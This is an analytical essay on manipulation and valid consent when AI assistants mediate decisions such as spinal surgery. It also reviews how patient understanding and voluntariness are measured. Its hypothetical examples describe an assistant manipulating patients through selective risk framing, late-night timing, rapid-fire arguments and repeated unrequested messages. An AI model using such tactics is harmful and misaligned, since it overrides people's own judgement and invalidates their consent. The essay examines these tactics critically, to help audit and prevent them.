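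Some tactics change a person's situation without impairing their judgment. Noggle retells a case by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man called Smith wants to be admitted to a psychiatric clinic. When the admitting officer refuses, Smith climbs a water tower. The police believe he is suicidal and bring him back, and the officer admits him despite not being fooled. The app company could do something similar by switching off the old version of the homework app, which collected less data, in the week before exams. The parent would see what was happening and would make no mistake in accepting the new terms. So a check on voluntariness has to cover people's options as well as the messages they receive.

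### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

AI developers have turned these ideas into working definitions, including a team mostly from Google. Their paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), counts an AI system's output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince users by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. Susser was a co-author, but the paper's definition of manipulative output doesn't require the influence to be hidden.

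One account distinguishes two kinds of harm from persuasion. Outcome harm comes from what the person comes to believe or do. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages the person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking whatever the outcome. Rational persuasion causes no process harm on this account, but it can cause outcome harm. For example, a system might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

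In the spinal case, a patient who weighs the evidence, agrees to surgery and wakes up paralysed has suffered an outcome harm but no process harm. If an assistant instead frightens her into an operation that cures her pain, she has suffered only a process harm. Outcomes matter a great deal to patients, but the result of an operation can neither supply consent that was missing beforehand nor cancel consent that was properly given. Process harm is therefore more important for consent.

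El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process for two more practical reasons. The first is that outcomes vary too much from person to person for a developer to predict. For example, advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. The second is that most technology companies had already directed their policies at harmful outcomes, such as content that encourages self-harm.

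People disagree about whether manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two independent grounds for its wrongness. The first, a Kantian one, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The second is that it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who don't. This second ground applies to even the best-informed AI system, which may have detailed information about spines but very little about how much a particular patient minds missing work.

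According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that some manipulation, in courtship for example, is harmless or even valuable. One reply is that a choice based on false information does less to advance the person's own ends, and so reduces their autonomy in at least one sense. This reply is easier to accept for surgery than for courtship, because the patient has only the surgeon's account to rely on.

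A later Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), tried to measure the two harms separately. It used the frequency of a model's manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer can't judge a model's influence by counting them. As Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, the second measure also includes changes that people made for good reasons, and someone persuaded by accurate evidence may not have been harmed.

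### "Doubled", or "one more person in a hundred"

People can also steer each other using only true statements. Suppose that postponing the spinal operation for a year raises the chance of permanent nerve damage from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A hospital that wants to operate soon can have its assistant say that waiting doubles the risk. Suppose the surgeon also offers an optional procedure that raises the chance of infection from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. The assistant can then say that the procedure causes one more infection per 100 patients. Both risks rise by the same amount, but the hospital has described each in the way that makes the patient more likely to agree.

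"Doubled" gives the ratio of the two risks (2/100 divided by 1/100 is 2), and "one more person in a hundred" gives the difference (2/100 minus 1/100 is 1/100). Both leave out the starting risk. "Doubled" would also be true of a rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 30 in 100 to 60 in 100, and "one more person in a hundred" would also describe a rise from 50 in 100 to 51 in 100. A patient who hears "from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100" can work out the ratio, the difference, and that her chance of escaping the damage falls from 99 in 100 to 98 in 100.

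For Susser and colleagues, whether using "doubled" is manipulative depends on whether the patient can see why the word was chosen. If the hospital picked it because people overreact to ratios, and she has no easy way of finding that out, the influence is hidden and exploits a weakness. If the assistant gives both figures and says it is stressing the ratio because the surgeon advises against delay, little is hidden.

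Noggle would ask whether the hospital was trying to put the patient in a faulty state, such as a belief that nerve damage is now likely or a fear out of proportion to a two percent risk. If she already knew that the starting risk was 1 in 100, "doubled" may not put her in such a state. On the 1996 version, the hospital's beliefs also matter. A surgeon who believes that patients take small risks too lightly, and who says "doubled" to raise their concern to the right level, isn't manipulating them even if they end up more worried than they should be.

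On Klenk's account, neither phrase is better in itself. The hospital is manipulating patients if it tested both phrases and kept whichever produced more signatures, even if that was the calmer one, but not if it chose "doubled" because patients who heard it could explain the danger of waiting more accurately. El-Sayed and colleagues list framing around a reference point and cherry-picking among the ways AI systems persuade, but "doubled" is also a relevant fact, so it can have features of both their categories, rational persuasion and manipulation. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

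A hospital has to phrase the risk somehow, but that doesn't excuse whatever phrasing it chooses. The claim that some influence is unavoidable is a familiar defence of nudges, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle changes in how choices are presented that steer people without force. Cafeteria managers have to put something at eye level, and surgeons who give both the survival rate and the death rate have to say one of them first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have an operation described as having a 90 percent survival rate than one described as having a 10 percent death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to this defence with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers and uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door. He isn't excused just because he couldn't avoid bumping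 into people.

The hospital could instead choose one format for stating risks and use it whichever option the figures favor. Describing the risk of waiting as "doubled" and the risk of the extra procedure as "one more in a hundred" would break that rule, and an auditor could see this from the transcripts without knowing anyone's intentions.

People sometimes leave out one of the figures with good intentions. Breakey (2023) discusses Anna, who is arguing with Bob about abortion and withholds true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. A surgeon might avoid saying "doubled" for the same reason. Breakey warns people to be careful when the parties to an argument expect different things of each other. This is often the case in consent conversations, because the patient may expect a complete account while the assistant is making a case.

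### When manipulated consent still counts

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, according to the Stanford entry, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. "Undermines" could also mean two things. It could mean that the consent is void, so it gives no permission and a surgeon who relies on it operates without authority. Or it could mean that the consent is defective, so it gives permission but the person has a legitimate complaint about how the other party got it. Contract law has a category between the two for agreements that stand unless the wronged party cancels them. Cancelling works for an airline ticket or a data licence, but it is little help to a patient whose surgeon has already removed part of a vertebra.

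If all manipulation made consent void, then on Klenk's definition much of ordinary commerce would lack valid consent, including the sale of the ticket with the clear refund terms. That would be absurd, and Klenk doesn't claim it. Even on the narrower definitions, some fairly small things would void consent, such as a well-timed compliment to a patient who had nearly made up her mind.

It seems better to ask how the manipulation affected the decision. If it left the patient with no idea what the surgeon would do, or badly wrong about a major risk, her consent is void by Dougherty's standard, provided the hospital knows that the mistake is why she agreed. If she has heard only that waiting doubles her risk, and types into the chat that she thinks nerve damage is now more likely than not, the hospital can't rely on her consent. If she was told that the risk rises "from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100"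 and then read a paragraph emphasizing the doubling, her consent is defective at most.

Pressure has degrees too. In an example by Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King, which the Stanford entry quotes, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best but agrees in order to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward and difficult, though not overwhelmingly so. If the drug is routine and the patient can stop taking it tomorrow, the consent seems defective but not void. The same displeasure might well void consent to irreversible surgery if the patient depends on that doctor for all her care.

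It also matters who did the manipulating. For Millum and Bromwich, illegitimate control spoils consent when it comes from the person seeking that consent. If the patient's brother pressures her without the surgeon's knowledge, the surgeon hasn't controlled her. An AI intermediary complicates this because the surgeon may be just as ignorant of what the hospital's assistant told her the night before. But the hospital chose the assistant and benefits when she signs, so it can't treat the assistant as an outside party like the brother. If a user's own agent manipulates the user into buying a flight, the airline is in a better position than the hospital, unless it pays the agent's developer for bookings.

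Consent remains valid when manipulation makes no difference to the decision. If a patient has already decided on surgery and then reads an alarming message about delay, she has still authorized the operation and the surgeon may proceed. The hospital has nonetheless wronged her by trying to manipulate her, and it should stop. A refusal withholds permission whatever caused it, so if manipulation leads her to refuse, the surgeon may not operate. The remedy is to correct the mistake and ask her again.

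### Whether persuasive skill is itself a threat

Some people think a sufficiently persuasive AI system can't obtain autonomous consent, even if it never lies or exploits a bias. They imagine a system that knows more and works faster than the user, and can win an argument from either side. If its operator had wanted the user to refuse, the user would have refused, so, they argue, the user's consent reflects the system's goal rather than the user's own judgement.

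The strength of the argument that persuasive skill threatens autonomy depends on how often an AI system can change a patient's decision. In an invented example, 90 of 100 similar patients would agree to surgery if the assistant argued for it, and 10 would agree if it argued against it. Assuming that nobody does the opposite of what the assistant argues, 80 patients would follow whichever recommendation it made, and the argument has force for them. If the numbers were 55 and 45, only 10 patients would follow the assistant, and the other 90 would give the same answer whichever side it took. Experimenters can measure how often real systems change patients' decisions, and the result may differ between a familiar decision and a new one.

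One reply is that good reasons improve a decision. A patient who changes her mind on learning that one person in a hundred ends up paralysed has used her judgement, and she would be no more autonomous if she had never found out. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Jürgen Habermas's ideal of deliberation, in which only the "better argument" has any force. By that standard, losing an argument to a system that is right does not threaten a person's autonomy.

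The system in the argument can persuade people to choose either option, which is a problem for the reply. On a close question, there may be good reasons for both answers, and a patient may reasonably change her mind as she hears them. On other questions, one option is plainly worse for her. If the system persuades people to take the worse option about as often as the better one, its success has little to do with the quality of its reasons. The reply holds up well if the system mostly fails when it argues for the worse option. The reply therefore needs evidence that people's answers depend on the strength of the case as well as the skill of the advocate.

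Speed raises a related problem. El-Sayed and colleagues say that putting sound arguments in language the listener can't follow is manipulation "masked as rational persuasion". By the same reasoning, making forty accurate points in a minute isn't rational persuasion if the patient can check only three. She may run out of objections and give in without being convinced. A system that made its three best points and waited would give her more chance to reject them.

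Another reply is that skilled doctors persuade too. Surgeons know far more about spines than their patients do, and if that were enough to undermine autonomy, almost no medical consent would be autonomous. So unequal knowledge alone does not undermine autonomy, but an AI system may still be worse than a doctor. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that conversational AI changes the risk: it can adjust its approach to each answer, it can persuade gradually over a long period, and no human reviews most of its conversations. Surgeons, unlike AI systems, can also lose their licences. And a bias in a widely used model affects many more people than one surgeon's bias towards operating.

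AI also makes persuasion easier to challenge. The patient can ask a different system for the best case against surgery, at midnight and for little money, which was never possible with second opinions from surgeons. AI's ability to argue both sides then protects her, because she can hear the strongest case for each before she decides. This works only if the second system is independent of the hospital, because the hospital's own assistant could easily argue the other side a little worse.

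Another reply is that persuasive skill has no influence when it isn't used. If the assistant only answers questions, its ability to argue a patient into surgery doesn't affect her decision, and her consent may be fully autonomous. This is right as a claim about influence. Philosophers in the republican tradition would object that people are less free when someone else could interfere with them at will, even if it never happens. But that objection is about the hospital's unchecked power over its patients, and it doesn't show that any particular patient's consent wasn't her own.

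Unused persuasive capability does change what outsiders can conclude from a patient's consent. A patient usually can't tell whether the assistant is answering her questions or manipulating her, and neither can an auditor who sees only that she agreed. This hardly matters if the system is weak at persuasion. But if it could have persuaded most people to agree against their interests, her agreement is poor evidence of an informed decision until the operator shows what the system was trying to do. Persuasive capability therefore doesn't prove that such consent is never autonomous, but it is a good reason to ask more of operators whose systems are highly persuasive and who want a particular answer.

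### Good reasons that nobody asked for

People who reply that good reasons improve a decision assume that offering them is unobjectionable. The philosopher George Tsai challenged this assumption in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). He argued that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, just as forcing or deceiving them for their own good can be, when it comes from distrust of their ability to find or weigh the evidence and intrudes on their deliberation. Suppose the spinal patient has heard the risks and says she wants to think it over alone. That evening the assistant sends her three more messages because the hospital doubts that she will reach the right answer by herself. The messages are accurate and well argued, but the assistant has taken over some of the thinking she wanted to do.

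None of this has to be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has every right to decide and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. It classifies this as excessive influence but not manipulation. Klenk might disagree about the assistant if the hospital sent the messages simply because they raise the number of signatures.

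There are several replies to Tsai where consent is concerned. The hospital has a duty to tell every patient about the risk of paralysis, so telling this one expresses no particular distrust of her. It also isn't disrespectful to assume that she doesn't know the complication rates for spinal surgery, since hardly anyone does. If she asks the assistant what it would recommend and why, she has invited its arguments. And treating someone paternalistically doesn't necessarily invalidate their consent. If one of the three messages makes a point that she accepts as important after thinking about it, the decision is still hers, even if she has reason to be annoyed about how the point reached her.

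These answers justify informing people better than they justify arguing with them. Once the patient knows the major risks and the alternatives, the duty to disclose is no longer a reason for the assistant to keep talking. A human doctor usually stops at that point, out of tact or because other patients are waiting. An assistant can easily send a fourth message, and a fifth the next morning. Respecting the patient's request to think alone means sending neither, unless she has asked for more or something important has changed.

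## How understanding is measured

A signed consent form doesn't show whether a spinal patient believes the risk of paralysis is one in a million or knows it is one in a hundred. Researchers have built dozens of instruments that might detect this difference, but they disagree about what the instruments should measure. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies of participants' understanding. Some researchers defined understanding as recalling facts, while others defined it as seeing how the facts apply to oneself, reasoning about them, or even choosing freely. A hospital that wants to evaluate its AI assistant therefore has many measures to choose from, but a patient who has understood almost nothing would do well on some of them.

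### Readability

The cheapest check doesn't involve patients at all. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs to follow a text. As *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials* explains, it is based on the length of the words and sentences. The formula is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

On the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula, a consent form that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59, or about grade 11.1. Cutting the averages to 12 words and 1.4 syllables lowers the score to 4.68 + 16.52 − 15.59, or about grade 5.6. An LLM can do this editing in seconds, and many patients will find the second version easier to read.

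The meaning of a text does not affect its readability grade. "About one patient in a hundred is paralysed" and "About one patient in a million is paralysed" get the same grade, because "hundred" and "million" both have two syllables.

Deleting the description of a risk can even lower the grade, since these descriptions often use long sentences and medical terms. For example, an invented passage with five sentences, 100 words and 160 syllables scores 11.1. One sentence, with 28 words and 56 syllables, explains the risk of paralysis. Without it, the passage averages 18 words per sentence instead of 20, and about 1.44 syllables per word instead of 1.6, so its grade falls to 8.5. Deleting a short, blunt warning such as "You could die" would raise the grade. A hospital that tells its assistant to keep every summary below grade 9 therefore also needs to check that the summaries still include the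 risks.

### Quizzes on the consent form

In the studies that Faisal and colleagues reviewed, researchers used the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) more than any other instrument. Joffe and colleagues published it in 2001 for people in cancer trials. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Part A has 20 statements about the trial, and participants mark whether they agree, disagree or are unsure. A correct answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. The score is the average of these points. In Part B, participants rate their own understanding of 14 topics from 1 to 5.

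A participant who marks "unsure" on every item in Part A scores exactly 50, and one who flips a coin between "agree" and "disagree" will average 50, so a score of 50 does not mean that someone understood half of the material. Participants who agree with everything get full marks wherever "agree" is the right answer, which is a drawback if the aim is to detect people who say yes to whatever they are asked.

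The questionnaire may be popular more because it takes only about seven minutes than because of its quality. Faisal and colleagues rate the evidence for its reliability and validity as low in their comparison of instruments but moderate in their conclusion.

The Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test has 14 questions. A rater gives two points for a correct answer, one for an incomplete or inadequate answer, and none for a wrong or missing one, so the maximum is 28 (Medical Algorithms, *The Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test*). Miller, O'Donnell and colleagues gave the test to 275 adults entering clinical trials (*The Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test*, 1996). Two investigators scored 50 of the tests separately, and their scores correlated at 0.84, so the result doesn't depend much on who marks the test.

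It is harder to show that the test measures understanding. Miller and colleagues found that scores correlated with vocabulary (0.44) and reading ability (0.39). A good test of comprehension would probably produce correlations like these, but so would a test that rewarded people for expressing themselves well. A patient who understands the operation but writes very short answers could lose half the points.

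Faisal and colleagues found strong evidence for only three instruments. The first is a questionnaire that interviewers in The Gambia read aloud in the participant's own language, so that people who can't read can show what they know. The second is the Participatory and Informed Consent (PIC) measure, which a researcher applies to a recording or transcript of the consent conversation. For each of 25 points, the researcher scores from 0 to 3 how well the recruiter explained it and, separately, how well the participant understood it. The third is a checklist for observers, which its developers tested only on scripted videos with actors.

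The PIC measure looks well suited to AI intermediaries, which produce a transcript anyway. But applying it takes a researcher almost an hour per conversation, and a patient who types only "ok" and "yes" gives the researcher nothing to score.

The timing of a test affects what its score means. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies in which researchers questioned people at times ranging from before they consented to five years afterwards. A low score after five years may only show that someone has forgotten, and a high score within the hour may reflect short-term memory. Only twelve of the studies that Faisal and colleagues reviewed tested people before they consented, when researchers could still correct a mistake.

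### What a pass mark lets through

A hospital can also use a quiz for gating, which means refusing to accept consent until the patient passes. Suppose it requires five correct answers out of six. If a patient guesses every answer and has probability *p* of getting each one right, the probability of passing is 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶. The first term covers the six ways of getting exactly five right, and the second covers getting all six right.

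With four options per question, *p* is 1/4 and the chance of passing by guessing is 19/4096, or about 0.5 percent. With true-or-false questions, *p* is 1/2 and the chance is 7/64, or about 11 percent. If the hospital allows one retake and the patient guesses afresh, the chance of passing at least once rises to 1 − (57/64)², or about 21 percent. With six attempts it is about 50 percent. If the software also shows which answers were wrong, a true-or-false retake does not test understanding, because the patient only has to switch those answers.

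Few patients know nothing, so partial knowledge is a bigger problem than pure guessing. A patient who knows four of the six answers needs only one correct guess on the other two to pass. Her chance of passing is 75 percent if the questions are true-or-false and 44 percent if each has four options. She could pass without knowing the answer to the question about paralysis.

Some published pass marks are lenient. In *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of a scan during pregnancy, good knowledge meant getting at least four of six true-or-false statements right. Someone guessing at random would reach that mark about 34 percent of the time. Women could also answer "I do not know", but this counted as wrong, so a woman who knew nothing and said so would always fail.

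Adding more options makes guessing harder, but the correct answer is still on the screen. Applied Clinical Trials' *Informed consent reading and understanding are not same* points out that multiple-choice questions test whether people recognize information, not whether they can recall it. A patient who picks "1 in 100" from a list as the risk of paralysis might not have come up with that figure, or even mentioned paralysis, if asked to name the risks herself.

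Any particular pass mark is also difficult to justify. According to *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"*, the biobank experts mentioned earlier moved sharply towards requiring less understanding once they learned how many people would fall short. In follow-up interviews they were unsure where the threshold should be. A partial solution is to require correct answers to certain questions. The Norwegian questionnaire in *Translation and adaptation of the multidimensional measure of informed choice* requires both a minimum score on knowledge of a prenatal test and a correct answer to the question about which conditions the test covers. A hospital could likewise require a correct answer about the risk of paralysis, so that a patient who missed it couldn't pass by knowing the visiting hours and the length of the operation.

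### Recall and appreciation

A patient can show perfect recall on a quiz and still lack appreciation, which means seeing that the information applies to oneself. For example, she may correctly write that one patient in a hundred ends up paralysed but feel sure that it couldn't happen to someone as fit as she is.

Most questionnaires don't distinguish recalling the consent form from appreciating how the information bears on one's own situation. In all but one of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, the questionnaires tested recall. The exception let participants look up the answers in the form, which is closer to the position of a patient deciding at home, but it didn't test appreciation either. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, include appreciation in their definition of understanding.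 Yet most of the components for which they could combine results, such as confidentiality and randomization, are facts about the trial.

The MacArthur interviews, based on work by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, test recall and appreciation separately. In the version for treatment decisions, an interviewer tells the patient about the condition, the recommended treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, and then asks questions in four areas. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* describes them:

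- Understanding: the patient puts the information into their own words (0 to 6 points).
- Appreciation: the patient acknowledges that the information applies to them and that the treatment might help (0 to 4).
- Reasoning: the patient compares the options and mentions their consequences, including some that the interviewer did not bring up (0 to 8).
- Expressing a choice: the patient states a clear choice and explains how they made it (0 to 2).

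Each answer earns two points if adequate, one if partly sufficient and none if insufficient. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that the manual gives neither a total score nor a threshold for competence. This makes sense, because points for careful reasoning shouldn't offset a patient's false belief about the risk.

A version for research participants has more questions about understanding, worth up to 26 points in *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*. UCSF's short form, the *3-Item version of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, has three open questions, about the study's purpose, risks and benefits. It is much quicker, but leaves out the questions about appreciation and adds up the three scores.

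*Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows why separate scores are useful. The researchers interviewed 56 patients in Germany who had consented to treatment but had not yet started it. The patients averaged 3.46 out of 4 for appreciation, which means accepting that the information applies to them, but only 3.33 out of 6 for understanding. Many were unsure whether their cancer was curable, and hardly any mentioned that they could choose treatment for their symptoms alone.

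The MacArthur interviews assess whether a patient is able to decide, so the interviewer explains the treatment before asking about it. This limits their use for evaluating an AI intermediary. A patient whom the hospital's assistant had misinformed might do well because the interviewer has just told her the correct facts. To test the assistant, researchers would have to let it explain the treatment and then ask the questions without adding anything. Scoring appreciation also takes judgement, because a patient who doubts the surgeon's forecast may be in denial or may have read a newer study.

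Teach-back is a less formal method in which someone asks the patient to explain the choice in her own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent* lists this kind of rephrasing, along with questionnaires, as a way to test whether people know the facts. Patients can hardly pass by guessing, and their answers can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to write a question about.

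Teach-back teaches people as well as testing them. After two corrections, a good final answer may show only that the patient can repeat the last thing she heard, and in a chat window she can copy and paste it. Her first answer is better evidence of how well the original explanation worked, so a hospital measuring this should record the first and last answers separately. *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* makes a similar distinction in its test of a digital tool for people with intellectual disability. Its multiple-choice quiz, adapted from the MacArthur questions on understanding, gave two points for a correct first answer. People who answered wrongly went back to the information and earned one point if their second answer was correct.

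Teach-back can also test appreciation, if the questions go beyond the text. "How many people are paralysed?" tests recall, while "What would you do about work and the stairs at home if it happened to you?" makes it harder for the patient to think of the risk as something that only happens to other people.

### Feeling informed

Asking people whether they understood is much easier than testing them. Part B of the QuIC does this, and so do the feedback buttons at the end of many chats. The answers are a poor substitute for a test. In the study by Miller and colleagues, 70 percent of participants rated their understanding as thorough, but the test showed that they understood less than they believed. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report an even larger gap in a study of rheumatology patients, of whom 51.4 percent rated their knowledge of the trial as high but only 14.3 percent showed high knowledge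 when tested.

The Decisional Conflict Scale measures how uncertain people feel about a decision, which is slightly different from how well they understand it. Its 16 statements, including one about knowing which options are available, cover five topics: feeling informed, being clear about one's values, having support, being uncertain, and being satisfied with the decision. People rate each statement from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and the average is multiplied by 25 to give a score from 0 to 100. Sprosen and colleagues classify scores below 25 as low conflict and scores above 37.5 as raised conflict.

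Researchers have tested this scale more thoroughly than most, and it can show that a patient needs more support, but not that she is informed. The spinal patient who is certain that paralysis almost never happens could score zero. An assistant could also lower the score by never mentioning physiotherapy, since a patient can more easily feel sure when there seems to be only one option. Some conflict is also reasonable when the choice is between constant pain and a small chance of paralysis.

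Sommerlatte and colleagues gave both this scale and the MacArthur interview to the same cancer patients and found no significant association between them. Only 45 patients completed the whole scale, so the study could have missed a modest link. Conflict rose with anxiety (a correlation of 0.56) and depression (0.51). At least in this group, the scale seems to have been more closely related to patients' distress than to their understanding.

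### Marteau's measure of informed choice

The psychologist Theresa Marteau and colleagues thought that a measure of informed choice should cover more than knowledge. Their Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, published in 2001, combines what people know about a screening test, whether they are in favour of having it, and whether they have it. The original has eight multiple-choice questions about knowledge and four seven-point items about attitude. A choice counts as informed if the person has good knowledge and acts in line with their attitude, either by having a test they want or by declining one they don't. Two of the eight possible combinations of knowledge (good or poor), attitude (positive or negative) and decision (accept or decline) therefore count as informed.

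When the measure is informed choice, an informed refusal counts as a success, so an operator can't improve the result just by getting more people to say yes. In *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test*, 28 women counted as having made an informed choice because they understood the screening, had thought about it, were against it and did not have the test.

The measure can also identify possible compliance. *Offering non-invasive prenatal testing as part of routine clinical service* used a version that also asks whether women had deliberated. Of the 197 women in its analysis, 17 knew the facts, had thought about the decision and had a negative attitude to the test, but had it anyway. Some may have gone along with what the clinic seemed to expect. Others may have disliked the test but wanted the result. The Dutch study of the pregnancy scan, for example, included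 "frightening" among its attitude items, and a woman can be frightened of a scan she very much wants. Researchers should therefore talk to the 17 women rather than assume that they all gave in.

The measure's main weakness is that it turns scales into yes-or-no categories. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* acknowledges that whether a choice counts as informed depends on which dimensions researchers include and where they put the cut-offs. The original cut-offs for knowledge and attitude were medians, so about half of the women would lack "good" knowledge even if all of them had understood the test well. The Norwegian version leaves undecided people out of the calculation rather than forcing them into a category. But they may be the easiest to steer, so leaving them out could hide much of an AI system's influence.

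The timing of the attitude questions matters too. Suppose an assistant frightens a patient into wanting surgery. If she then answers the knowledge questions correctly, reports a positive attitude and agrees to the surgery, her choice counts as informed. If the hospital had also recorded her attitude before the conversation, it would know that the assistant had changed her mind, but not whether the assistant had used good reasons.

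### Why acceptance rates can't measure informed choice

Most operators already have an acceptance rate, which can be measured without a questionnaire, but it reveals little about understanding. *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening* reports a British trial in which about 95 percent of the women had a positive attitude to screening for these inherited blood disorders, and most were screened. But their knowledge was low, and only 30.6 percent made an informed choice. Many of the others might have made the same decision if they had known more, but the high uptake couldn't show whether they would have.

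An acceptance rate can hide large differences between two systems. In an invented example, two assistants each explain an option to 400 users, and it suits 300 of them. With the first assistant, 80 percent of users accept, whether or not the option suits them. With the second, 95 percent of the users it suits accept, as do 35 percent of the rest. Both assistants have an overall acceptance rate of 80 percent.

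| | Accepted, of the 300 it suits | Accepted, of the 100 it doesn't suit | Acceptance rate | Made the choice that suits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 240 | 80 | 80% | 260 of 400 |
| Second assistant | 285 | 35 | 80% | 350 of 400 |

Both operators report an acceptance rate of 80 percent. With the first assistant, users are equally likely to accept whether or not the option suits them, and 140 of the 400 make the wrong choice. With the second, 50 do. The rate would also be 80 percent if all 100 users the option doesn't suit accepted it, along with 220 of the others. Since the option suits only 75 percent of users, any acceptance rate above 75 percent means that some people accepted an option that doesn't suit them.

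The two middle columns are far more useful than the overall rate, but they don't measure informed choice either. The second assistant might have worked out what suited each user and steered them to it without explaining anything. The figures also depend on how someone decides whom the option suits. They may reflect the operator's interests if the operator decides, or the assistant's influence if the operator asks users after they have talked to the assistant.

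### Which measures can detect compliance

Compliance can take at least two forms, and different measures detect them. A patient may agree to spinal surgery without following the explanation because she wants the chat to end. Another may understand the operation and not want it, but give in after the assistant's fourth message. The acceptance rate would not reveal either case, and the first patient may also report that she understood everything and has no doubts.

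A good test of comprehension can identify the first patient. It should take place before she decides and require her to explain the main risks and alternatives in her own words. Someone other than the assistant's operator should choose the questions, because an operator who knows them in advance can have the assistant coach patients on the answers.

The second patient would pass that test. Marteau's measure could identify her by the mismatch between her attitude and her action, if she reports her attitude honestly. Researchers can also ask directly about pressure. The Decision Making Control Instrument, described in *Facilitating the Informed Consent Process Using Teleconsent*, has nine items on perceived voluntariness, trust and confidence in one's decision, with separate scores for the person's own control and for control by others. The Brief Informed Consent Evaluation Protocol has 12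 open questions, and according to *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* its topics include pressure to take part.

Researchers rarely measure whether consent is voluntary. One review that Sprosen and colleagues summarize counted 179 measures from trials of consent procedures; 156 dealt with knowledge or understanding and 9 with voluntariness. In *Adequacy of measures of informed consent in medical practice*, Sherman, Kilby and colleagues (2021) examined 16 scales and found none that covered information, comprehension and voluntariness together. A hospital would therefore need to combine several instruments to measure all three. It could record what the patient wants before the assistant starts, test her comprehension before she consents or refuses, and have someone independent ask her afterwards whether she felt pressured.

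Even this combination would miss pressure that the patient didn't notice. If the assistant asked a patient at 11 p.m., when she was most anxious, she might truthfully report that nobody had pressed her. To detect such pressure, researchers have to compare groups of patients. They could randomly assign patients to get the same explanation and question either in the morning or late at night. If more patients agree at night but understand no more, the timing caused the extra agreement. With volunteers making an imaginary choice, researchers could also change the facts, for example by raising the risk of paralysis from 1 in 100 to 20 in 100. If just as many people still agree, the risk probably has little influence on their decisions. Experiments like these can show that an assistant produces compliance, but not which of the patients who agreed were complying.

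## What people understand of what they agree to

Most people who join a clinical trial know that they can leave it, but only about half understand that chance decides which treatment they get. These averages come from Tam and colleagues, who combined 103 studies published up to October 2013, covering 135 cohorts of 8 to 1,789 people. They excluded studies that tried to improve understanding, so their figures describe consent as researchers ordinarily obtain it.

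| Component | Participants who understood it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| Nature of the study (that it is research) | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Voluntary participation | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
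| Alternative treatment after withdrawal | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| That the study compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| That success is uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

About two thirds of participants understood the risks, but only 55 percent could name one. The figures come from partly different cohorts, so the gap is approximate. Such a gap would appear if some people recognize a risk on a list but can't recall it unprompted.

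The table doesn't show how many people understood everything. If the rates for withdrawal, purpose, risks and randomization all described the same group, at most 52 percent of that group could have understood all four. If understanding of each component were independent of the others, the share would be 0.758 × 0.696 × 0.670 × 0.521, or about 18 percent. The true figure is probably between the two, since people who follow one part of an explanation tend to follow the rest.

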